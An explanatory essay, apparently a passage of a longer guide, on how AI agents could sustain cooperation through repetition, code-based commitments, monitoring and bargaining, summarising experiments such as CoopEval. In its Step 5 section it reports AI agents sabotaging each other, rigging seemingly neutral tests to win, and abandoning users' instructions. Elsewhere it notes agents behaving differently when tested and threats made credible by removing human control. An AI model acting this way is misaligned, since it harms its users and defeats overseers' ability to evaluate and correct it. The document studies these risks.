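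Simulating an agent or comparing copies also doesn't require understanding. Two firms that run the same model can check that their files are identical, whereas two people can't compare their minds this way. But the firms would have to compare everything that affects the model's behaviour, including its instructions, memory and tools.

AIs might also redesign themselves to be more transparent, because an agent that others can trust can make more deals. Leskelä therefore thinks early AI systems might be poor at commitment and their successors much better at it. She adds that an agent could make secret preparations before becoming transparent, so even a complete inspection might miss them.

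**A firm could publish a cooperative program and run a different one.** If the others can't tell, the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues applies and cooperation collapses. But the others can deter the switch without being certain to catch it. If they notice it before they act, which happens with probability p, none of them restrains itself. The firm therefore gets 9 if nobody notices and 0 if somebody does, compared with 6 if it runs the program it published. It has no reason to switch if 9(1 − p) ≤ 6, or p ≥ 1/3. This holds even if the firm is impatient, because the others respond in the same round.

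A neutral host could run all ten programs. Some computer chips can also produce a signed record of the software they are running, although the firms would then have to trust the chip's maker. Neither method helps if the program doesn't control everything that matters. A firm could run the agreed program in nine factories and secretly open a tenth, so the firms would still need some of the monitoring in Step 3.

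A related problem with simulation is that the theory assumes a program can't tell whether it is in a simulation or making a real choice. An AI agent that could tell would cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters cheating only if a program can't distinguish tests from real choices.

**A jointly built arbitrator could have hidden flaws.** One of the builders might add a weakness that only it knows about. Leskelä argues that if several agents of similar ability build the arbitrator together, each can be fairly confident that none of the others has secretly biased it. This seems too optimistic if one of them is much better than the rest at hiding things. The agents would also have to inspect an arbitrator more capable than they are, even though they decided to build it because they couldn't understand each other.

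Greater intelligence might not be enough for the arbitrator to do its job. Leskelä points out that no person could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that scientists still mostly can't explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

It would also be expensive. The ten firms gain a total of 60 a round from full cooperation, so an arbitrator that costs more than that isn't worth building. Leskelä thinks the expense might be temporary, if the agents need the arbitrator only until they have made their most valuable agreements. For a narrow agreement, a short program that holds a deposit from each firm would be cheaper and much easier to inspect. The program would still need reliable evidence that a firm had broken the agreement before it could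 keep that firm's deposit.

### Whether people could join or verify the agreements

Leskelä analyzes commitments between AIs and mostly leaves aside whether AIs can bind themselves to people. People are at a disadvantage because they can't publish their minds as code or let an AI check that a copy of them would keep a promise.

People can still take part through institutions. Critch and colleagues count institutions among the players in such games, since one company can read another's bylaws. A town could pass a public rule, or put money into a program that pays out under stated conditions. Glass's game suggests that plain English might be enough for some agreements, so people who can't program could write their own terms.

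To join an agreement, people also need something to offer or withhold. In the introduction's version of the ten-producer example where only people are harmed, each firm loses 4 by restraining itself, and the people nearby gain 50. A town that could only read the firms' programs would learn that the firms were going to do harm. But if it could bind itself to pay 5 to each firm that restrains itself, each firm would gain 1 and the town would gain 45 per firm. Each side would have to be sure that the other would keep the agreement. A program holding the money could reassure both, if it had reliable emissions readings.

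Verifying an agreement is in some respects easier than joining one, because an inspector needs no bargaining power. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that people can inspect and test a strategy written as code, and sometimes prove things about it, which they can't do with a neural network's parameters. A regulator could require the ten firms to publish the programs that control their emissions. Without such a rule, the firms have a reason to show their code to each other but not to anyone else.

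Most people would also need an AI to read the code for them, and would have to trust it. If that AI ran on the same model as the firms' agents, it might share their blind spots or their interest in hiding something. An inspector could reduce this risk by requiring programs short enough for a person to read, even if that ruled out more elaborate agreements.

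## Step 5: Compare the theory with how AI agents behave

Steps 1 to 4 showed when cooperation is possible, but in most of those cases permanent defection is possible too. Which of the two happens depends on how the agents play. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having six language models play four games against each other, then changing the rules in ways that should make cooperation worthwhile.

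### Repetition, mediators and contracts

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which played both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in these games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were the same as in the introduction.
- **Public-good game.** Three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which pays every player half a point per contribution. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do.
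- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both get the lower price, but the seller who named it also takes 2 from the other. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, until both ask for 2.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest in the other's business, and the other decides whether to share the returns.

In the repeated version, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. That probability is high enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in all four games, since the highest threshold is 0.625, in the trust game. In other versions, the players met only once but could use the mediators and contracts described in Step 4. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the models voted on which one to use.

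Tewolde and colleagues put the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. A score of 0.5 means the players got half of the possible gain from cooperating. The table also gives the scores for the public-good game alone, because it is the closest of the four games to the ten-producer example.

| Rules | Average over the four games | Public-good game alone |
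|---|---|---|
| One meeting | 0.072 | 0.034 |
| Repetition with the same players | 0.587 | 0.332 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 0.474 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.876 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 0.321 | 0.172 |
| Changing partners, with past partners' records too | 0.227 | 0.102 |

When the agents met only once, the results agreed with the theory. The newer models nearly always defected, and only GPT-4o often cooperated. Repeating the game helped much less than it could have. In the public-good game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, before anyone had given them a reason to.

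Contracts probably did best because they leave the agents so little to work out. In the public-good game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use a mediator even when it would have helped them. But the experiment enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost, so it tested whether models can write and accept a good contract, not the enforcement problems in Step 4.

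Contracts also moved a lot of points between players. In the public-good game, Qwen averaged about 1.8 points, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives each player. Claude averaged about 0.8, less than it would have got if nobody had cooperated, although its results varied widely.

The models may also have recognised the games. The researchers left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, but the prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as in many textbooks. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models did well in that game partly because it appears often in their training data. The points were also worth nothing outside the game. An AI that runs a firm would face larger temptations, and its goals would come from its training as well as its instructions.

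### When better-scoring models spread

Users may switch to whichever model earns them the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by giving six models equal shares of a population and letting the shares of the better-scoring ones grow over 1,000 steps. When agents met only once, the other models exploited GPT-4o until its share fell almost to zero, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. The average score rose to 0.992 with repetition, 0.999 with contracts and 1.000 with mediators.

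This supports the hopeful claim because it suggests that competition can favour cooperative models under the right rules. As a successful model spreads, it mostly meets copies of itself, so models that cooperate well with their own copies do best.

But the simulation could select only from six general-purpose models, none of them designed to exploit the others. A developer who stood to profit from such a model might build one.

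### When partners change

Cooperation was much weaker when each model met a new partner every round, even though it could see the partner's record. Also showing it the records of the partner's past partners lowered the average score from 0.321 to 0.227. In theory this should have helped, because it lets a player tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so players had no reason to build a good record.

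In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got better results by letting agents gossip. In their main game, nine agents running on the same model take turns as donor and recipient. A donor can pay 1 to give the recipient 5, and no pair meets twice. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

Without gossip, the four models that the researchers classed as reasoning models never gave anything. With gossip and a δ of 0.99, they gave between 69% and 100% of the time.

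In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the models in *CoopEval* may have struggled because they had no agreed way to interpret a record. Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Cooperation dropped sharply when they replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 and didn't tell the agents what the digits meant. The ten firms might have the same problem if they published their emissions without agreeing on what counts as a breach.

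Gossip also worked when some agents lied. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two. In a simulated market, buyers posted reviews of sellers who could save money by making poor products. Sellers running on DeepSeek's reasoning model made high-quality products 99% of the time, compared with 11% without reviews. The buyers benefited because they were players and could punish a bad seller.

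### Whether patience makes a difference

Zhu and colleagues also varied δ in the donation game. Giving can be an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/5, the cost of a gift divided by its value to the recipient. The agents should therefore never give at a δ of 0.1, but could at 0.5 or 0.99. These are the percentages of opportunities to give that donors took:

| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
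| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning on) | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| **Chat models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning off) | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |

The behavior of o4-mini and DeepSeek with reasoning closely fit the theory. GPT-4o mini gave almost every time, whatever δ was. It also gave 96% of the time in a version of the game with a known ending, where the reasoning models almost never gave.

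This is evidence that some models can act on a discount factor they are given, as the models in Step 2 did with deadlines. It doesn't show how patient they would be without one. The prompts also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Without this explanation, DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini still gave every time at a δ of 0.99. It is less clear whether they would have stopped giving at 0.1.

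Other models seem to ignore patience. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly responded to the chance of another round. In *CoopEval*, raising that chance from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but this is a weak test because both values are above the grim-trigger and risk-based thresholds. The results with changing partners are harder to reconcile with the theory. When models saw only their partner's own record, their score in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose.

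Agents that learn by trial and error do respond to patience, but they need a lot of it. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, studied Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table that estimates how much each action is worth in the long run, given what both players did last time. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

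new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate for the next round).

Here α sets how fast the agent learns. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, and these random choices become rarer as training goes on.

Kasberger and colleagues trained pairs of these agents on prisoner's dilemmas with four values of δ and three payoffs for mutual cooperation, and compared them with people who played the same games. With the standard settings, the agents generally cooperated more as δ rose, but never in more than 60% of rounds. People cooperated more than the agents in all twelve combinations, although the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

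The agents often defected even when cooperation was the safer choice. In one game, the grim-trigger threshold was 0.4 and the risk-based threshold was about 0.61. At a δ of 0.75, above both thresholds, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the agents less than 1%. The risk-based threshold therefore seems too low to predict cooperation among agents that learn together from scratch. The algorithm in Step 1 whose behavior seemed to match this threshold had an easier task, because it learned against fixed imitations of human players.

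With much more random exploration during training, the agents cooperated slightly more than people when δ was 0.95 and the payoff from cooperation was medium or high, but they still cooperated less in most other cases. These agents have a memory of only one round and no information about other players' motives, so they are a poor guide to agents built on language models.

### Whether reasoning leads to free-riding

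Better reasoning could make an agent more likely to free-ride, that is, to benefit from a public good without contributing to it. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in support. Li and Shirado found that reasoning models cooperated less in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that such models became free-riders in public-good games.

Newer results complicate this. In *CoopEval*, recent models defected in single meetings whether or not they used reasoning. In the donation game with gossip, three of the four reasoning models almost never gave at a δ of 0.1, where giving couldn't benefit them, but gave much more often at higher values. The fourth, Kimi K2, gave about half the time even at 0.1. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives, rather than less cooperative in general.

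That would make the design of the agreement more important for the ten firms. A model that cooperates out of habit might restrain its firm's emissions even under a badly designed agreement, while one that reasons well would look for ways to exploit its flaws. However, experiments on memory show that reasoning can also undermine beneficial cooperation.

### Long memories

*CoopEval*'s repeated games lasted only 15 rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. Two or three copies of one model played together, and the researchers varied how many past rounds each copy could see. They tested seven models whose parameters anyone can download.

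Cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten it stayed at 95% or more. Here are some examples:

| Model and game | Seeing 2 rounds | Seeing 10 rounds | Seeing 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public-good game | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51% | 32% | 10% |
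| Llama-3.3-70B, public-good game | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The folk theorem gives no reason to expect this. A δ of 0.99 is far above the thresholds in these games, and a player with a long record can always ignore the older part.

But the theory does explain why long memories endanger cooperation among players who can't forgive. Suppose each of the ten firms accidentally fails to restrain itself in 1% of rounds. A record of the last two rounds has an 18% chance of containing at least one accident, while a record of the last 80 rounds is almost certain to contain one. If the firms restrain themselves only when the record shows no accidents, the longer record will soon end their cooperation.

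Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the record or its contents caused the decline. In the trust game, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of cooperation, keeping the number of rounds the same. Cooperation largely recovered in all five models they tried, so the models were reacting to past defections rather than to the length of the record.

Asking the models to reason before choosing often made them cooperate less. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time without written reasoning and only 6.9% of the time with it. The models often listed past defections in their reasoning, which may have made another defection easier to justify. Continued cooperation would have earned them more, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning only makes models better at following incentives.

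Training can reverse the decline. Liu and colleagues trained the small model Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public-good game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate, which would make it easy to exploit.

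This creates a problem for monitoring. Step 3 gave reasons to keep lasting records, so a cheat can't escape punishment by changing its name or its model. The ten firms could keep such records but agree in advance when each punishment ends, so their agents don't have to decide whether to forgive.

### Copies of one model

If the same model ran all ten firms, the copies would probably make the same choice, which might make cooperation less risky (see Step 1), but they might also all choose to defect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

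Anthropic gives no figures for this game. If the agents knew when it would end, the theory predicts a joint defection near the end. But other experiments also suggest that copies think alike. In one, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

An agent could also cooperate because it is similar to the other player. If A knows that B will probably make the same choice, A can expect about 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, even in a single round. Tewolde reports that language models generally cooperate more when told that they are similar to the other player. But arbitrary similarity scores had about the same effect as scores from a meaningful test, and the models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. A firm could exploit this by giving its rivals a false score.

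### People playing against an AI

People can cooperate with an AI in a repeated game if the two can talk first. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, some against GPT-5.2 and some against each other. The chance of another round was 0.8, above both the grim-trigger threshold of 0.35 and the risk-based threshold of about 0.65.

Without a chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One chat before the game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it only to 85%. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than with another person, though the gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

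This is consistent with the theory, in which talk changes nothing in a single prisoner's dilemma but can help players in a repeated game settle on one of the many equilibria. GPT-5.2 also made cooperation easy. It cooperated at the start of at least nine out of ten games, and when cooperation broke down, the person was almost always the first to defect. However, the same model defected in the one-off games in *CoopEval*.

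People were less good at enforcing cooperation. They nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. When players chatted before every round, about 40% of people playing against the AI cooperated whatever it did, compared with 15% of those playing against another person. This was the most common strategy against the AI. These estimates are uncertain because the AI rarely gave people a reason to punish it. But an AI that tried to exploit people might easily succeed with many of them.

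### A contest over one codebase

Anthropic also ran an experiment with no payoff table for the agents to recognise. The company assigned three copies of one Claude model to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. The agents had four hours per run, and Anthropic ran the contest 120 times for each model.

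All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

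The trend is encouraging, but the high truce rate includes some runs with the Mythos models in which one agent first used force, locking the others out, then reversed this and made peace. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly. Every contest was between copies of one model, so the results may not carry over to ten firms whose agents come from different developers.

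In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up their sabotage and asked a person to step in. But in several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter themselves by holding a contest over which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the other two handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

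## Step 6: Work out which agreement they would reach and who gains most

Like the agents in Anthropic's contest, the ten firms might all want a settlement but disagree about its terms. If they are patient, the folk theorem allows many agreements, so which one they reach must depend on something other than patience. For example, all ten might restrain themselves and get 6 each, or five might restrain themselves and get 1 each while the other five get 5 each.

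### Focal points and imitation

Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can often coordinate on an option just because it stands out. Such an option is called a focal point. In 1990, the economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden offered people money for naming the same English city as an anonymous partner. Most chose London, while people with no reason to match anyone often named their home town.

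If the ten firms are identical, full restraint stands out because it treats them all alike. Real firms differ, so there may be several focal points. A large polluter might suggest that every firm cut its emissions by the same percentage, while a small one might suggest the same limit for every firm. Copies of one model might find the same option obvious, but copies that work for different firms would still have a reason to argue for different options. Existing property rights can also serve as a focal point (see Step 8).

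Firms might also copy whoever is doing best. Suppose agents meet in pairs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma from Step 1, and less successful agents copy more successful ones. With δ = 0.6, grim trigger earns more than constant defection only if over two thirds of the agents already use it. Cooperation spreads above that threshold and dies out below it. More patience lowers the threshold, just as it reduced the trust needed in Step 1.

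Among the ten firms, imitation could instead make the agreement collapse. If only five restrain themselves, a member that copies its more profitable neighbours stops restraining itself, and the agreement ends. But if firms compared whole industries, they would copy the cooperative one, because firms earn 6 where everyone cooperates and 0 where nobody does.

### Calling off the punishment

An agreement also has to hold up when firms can renegotiate after a breach. Under grim trigger, all ten firms lose 6 a round forever after one breach, including the nine that did nothing wrong. Any of them could propose to forget the breach and start again, and all ten would gain by accepting. But if firms expect to be forgiven, the threat of punishment won't deter them from breaching the agreement.

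*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) studies which agreements between two players survive this problem. At a minimum, it requires that an agreement never lead to a situation that both players like less than some other situation in the same agreement. Grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer cooperation to endless punishment.

The solution is a punishment that benefits the punisher. If A cheats in the prisoner's dilemma, A has to cooperate for one round while B defects, and then both cooperate again. B gets 3 in that round, so it doesn't want to call off the punishment. A gains 1 by cheating and loses 2δ in the next round, so the threat works if δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger. A player that patient will also accept its punishment, since refusing only postpones it. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*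 proves that sufficiently patient players can use such punishments to sustain any payoffs the folk theorem allows in that game. In many other games, however, Farrell and Maskin find that the chance to renegotiate rules out some cooperative outcomes.

The fines in Step 3 would work similarly for the ten firms. When one firm is fined, the other nine gain by collecting the fine, so they have no reason to waive it. Agents that had irrevocably bound themselves to grim trigger wouldn't renegotiate either, but one false alarm would end their cooperation permanently.

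### Why a longer future can delay agreement

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling treated bargaining as a separate problem from enforcement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, combines the two. In his model, two states have to choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. They hold out until one gives in, and both lose out while they have no deal. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either can break the deal.

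The states have no reason to bargain seriously if they are too impatient for either deal to last, and nothing to argue about if only one deal would last. If both would last, each state has a reason to hold out for the one it prefers, because it will benefit from that deal for a long time. The ten firms are in a similar position. Patience lets them sustain agreements that leave some firms out (see Step 1), and every firm would like to be left out.

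Fearon calculates how long the two states can expect to wait if neither gives in immediately. Let D be the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deal, let c₁ and c₂ be what each state loses per year without a deal, and let r be the discount rate. Each deal divides a benefit of 1 per year between them. The expected delay in years is

D / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)].

In Fearon's example, D is 1 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal. The expected delay is one year at a discount rate of 10% and ten years at a rate of 1%.

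The patient states don't mind this, because at either rate the delay reduces the value they place on an agreement by about 9%. But if the agreement would stop harm to people, those people suffer it for ten years instead of one.

Fearon finds some support for this in history. In 1955, the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the US should not give up the bargaining power it had from its greater capacity to build weapons, because the Soviet economy couldn't keep up for ever. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. Border disputes can last for decades, while states often agree on short-term matters such as supporting a currency. However, Fearon notes that discount rates are hard to measure and that talks also drag on for other reasons, such as complex issues.

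The model also allows only two deals. In standard models where the parties can propose any compromise and know everything relevant about each other, they agree at once. Delay can still occur when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a side can hold out to show that it is able to wait. AI agents that could inspect each other might have less need to show this.

### Patience as bargaining power

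Even when the parties agree immediately, patience can affect the terms. In the standard model, published by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, two players divide a cake of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, they swap roles and try again in the next round, when each values the cake less according to its own discount factor. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, proves that the model has only one perfect equilibrium outcome.

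Let x be the share player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share player 2 keeps when it proposes. If player 2 rejects an offer, it can get y in the next round, which is worth δ₂y now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly δ₂y and keeps

x = 1 − δ₂y.

By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Substituting this into the first equation gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

Here is what an AI gets when it bargains with a person.

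| AI's δ | Person's δ | AI's share if it proposes first | AI's share if the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 92% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9% | 8% |

If the AI's δ is 0.99 and the person's is 0.9, the AI gets almost everything, whoever goes first. They agree on the first offer, so the AI never has to wait.

The AI has this advantage only if it is more patient than the other side, and Step 2 gave reasons to doubt that it will be. An agent that cares only about the few months before its replacement would be in the weak position. If both sides can borrow and lend at 5%, both should discount money at 5%, and they would split the gains about equally. The person most at risk is one who needs money now and can't borrow.

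In Krier's picture, AI agents would bargain for people. An agent that adopted an impatient user's discount rate would also adopt the user's weak bargaining position. The user might do better with a more patient agent, as long as the other side believed that the user wouldn't overrule it.

The formula depends on several other assumptions:

- **There are only two players.** With three or more, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any division. For ten equally patient players who take turns in a certain way, Ray's condition is only that δ is above 1/9.
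- **Nothing else happens while they disagree.** The ten firms would still be choosing whether to do harm. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, show that when players play a game during the talks, there can be many equilibria, some with long delays, even if everyone is fully rational and informed.
- **Neither side can get a better deal elsewhere.** If the person could get 40% of the cake from someone else, the AI would have to offer at least that much.
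- **Players care only about their own share.** People often reject offers they consider unfair. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, finds that fairness and learning affected the results as well as rational calculation.

The 92% is therefore a prediction for a private deal between two well-informed parties, one of whom has no alternative partner. We can infer little from it about how ten firms would divide the burden of restraint.

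### How commitment can cause conflict

A firm that can bind itself may get better terms without being patient. Suppose one of the ten firms irrevocably commits to never restraining itself, before the others have made any promises. The other nine get 5 each if they go ahead without it and 0 if they give up, so they go ahead. The firm that committed gets 9 instead of 6.

Every firm would like to do this, but it can work for at most five. If six firms commit at the same time, the remaining four would gain nothing by restraining themselves, and all ten get 0. The nine could prevent this by committing first to restrain their harm only if all ten do. So firms that want a fair deal and firms that want to exploit it both have a reason to commit early.

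Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that AIs will bind themselves before they have thought enough about the consequences. For instance, two AIs might each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, of which B can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, they fight, even though each demands only what it considers fair.

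The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, points out that even a short delay could cause such a clash. If each AI can lock in a demand for 60% before it can verify what the other has done, both may do so.

Programs that read each other's code can also fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants, A and B, have to choose one of three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each side expects the other's program to give way to a firm demand, both submit programs that always insist on their own favourite time, so the meeting never happens and both get 0.

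One objection is that a sensible agent would refuse to reward anyone for committing first. If everyone knew this, nobody would gain from a race. But the agent would have to make its refusal known before the others committed, and it might still clash with an agent that had a different idea of what to refuse. Kokotajlo thinks concern for reputation is enough to prevent most such conflicts in ordinary life, and isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem for AI.

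Commitment also makes threats more effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Victims have more reason to pay if the hacker can commit to restoring the files. A threat may also be more credible if no person can cancel it, which gives whoever makes it a reason to remove human control. A false alarm could then cause the threat to be carried out, with nobody able to stop it.

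### Ways to make a clash less costly

A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation suggests that an agent could threaten to fight only if the other side refuses a particular split, instead of demanding that it give up everything. This works if both sides calculate the same split but can fail if they don't, as the example with 67 and 50 shows. Another proposal is a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, so that agents can withdraw incompatible demands.

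Other researchers look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever the outcome would otherwise have been. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties that would go to war over some territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each party the same chance of winning the territory as the war would. They would have to agree on those odds, but not on who deserves the territory.

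*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies the idea to the game of chicken. Both players first commit to producing the payoffs in the right-hand column, then write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper.

| What they write | Payoffs in the real game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
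| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves the players' incentives unchanged, so they should write down whatever they would have done in the real game. The agreement makes nobody worse off, and it makes a clash much less harmful.

The gains come from an extra option that gives A 8 and B nothing, which B would never normally choose. Unless both players write "dare", B takes this option and A pays B between 3 and 5. If both write "dare", they draw lots and crash only five times out of twelve.

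Without the spare option, payments between the players can't improve this game, because every outcome except a crash already gives them the highest possible total of 6. They could still gain by selling a promise to an investor. They agree never to actually crash, but to pay the investor 24 if both write "dare", which leaves each of them with −9 as before. If the investor expects each player to dare one time in six, this promise is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The players split the price, so both gain no matter what they write.

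DiGiovanni and colleagues use programs that renegotiate if their original demands would clash, looking for a better outcome that both are written to accept. Under certain assumptions, every player is willing to use such a program and gets at least as much as it would by giving in completely. In the meeting example, each player gets at least 1 instead of 0. But when two players divide a cake, a player that gives in completely can get nothing, so the guarantee is worthless.

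An agent could also protect itself from threats by adopting a surrogate goal, which means treating something harmless as if it mattered. Suppose an agent that runs a hospital also acts as if it cared about a worthless digital token. If the token is slightly easier to threaten than the patients, a blackmailer should threaten the token instead. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that the blackmailer has to believe in the new goal, and that the agent has to be just as willing to give in as before. Otherwise the blackmailer might go back to threatening the patients.

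**Agents may not agree on which improvement to use.** Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, payments made improvements available much more often. But they also tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements, because players could use payments to shift gains from one player to another.

**Making a clash less damaging may encourage bolder demands.** A player who expects to lose 2 instead of 9 has less reason to be cautious. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to accept an arrangement that limits the damage only if they can check that it won't make the other side more aggressive. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read each other's programs exactly and that no player expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate.

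**Agents may commit too early.** An AI that has locked in a crude demand may be unable to adopt a better procedure later. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but it has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about them.

### What patience and commitment predict about the terms

Two agreements that restrain the same harm can have very different terms. In the town from Step 4, each firm's restraint costs it 4 a round and is worth 50 to the people nearby. Any payment to the firm between 4 and 50 leaves both sides better off, so they have a gain of 46 to divide.

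If the town and a firm are equally patient, Rubinstein's model predicts a payment of about 27. If the firm's δ is 0.99, the town's is 0.9 and the firm proposes first, the payment rises to about 46, and the town keeps only 4 of the 50. The firm limits its harm either way, so someone who measured only emissions would see no difference.

Commitment could push the payment further in either direction. If the firm can bind itself first to accept no less than 49, the town's best reply is to pay 49. If the town can bind itself first to pay no more than 5, the firm's best reply is to take 5. But if both bind themselves before either learns of the other's commitment, they reach no deal and the harm continues.

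## Step 7: Ask who pays for the cooperation

In Step 6, each firm's restraint was worth 50 to the town, but the town could end up with only 4 of that. Still, the firms had a reason to deal with the town because it had money to offer. Outsiders, who have no part in the agreement, can do much worse.

### What the folk theorem guarantees an outsider

However patient the players are, an equilibrium guarantees each player only its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it. How much protection this gives depends on what someone can do when everyone else is against them.

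Suppose the town's payoff is 0 when no firm restrains itself. The firms could also dump waste in the river, which would lower the town's payoff to −1,000 a round. If the residents can't respond, their guarantee is −1,000. If they can move away and get −300 a round instead, their guarantee is −300. When a player has no effective move, the others can hold it to the worst payoff they can inflict.

This is a limit on how bad things could get, not a forecast, since the firms may gain nothing by dumping waste. But the guarantee doesn't depend on δ, so it doesn't improve if the firms become more patient.

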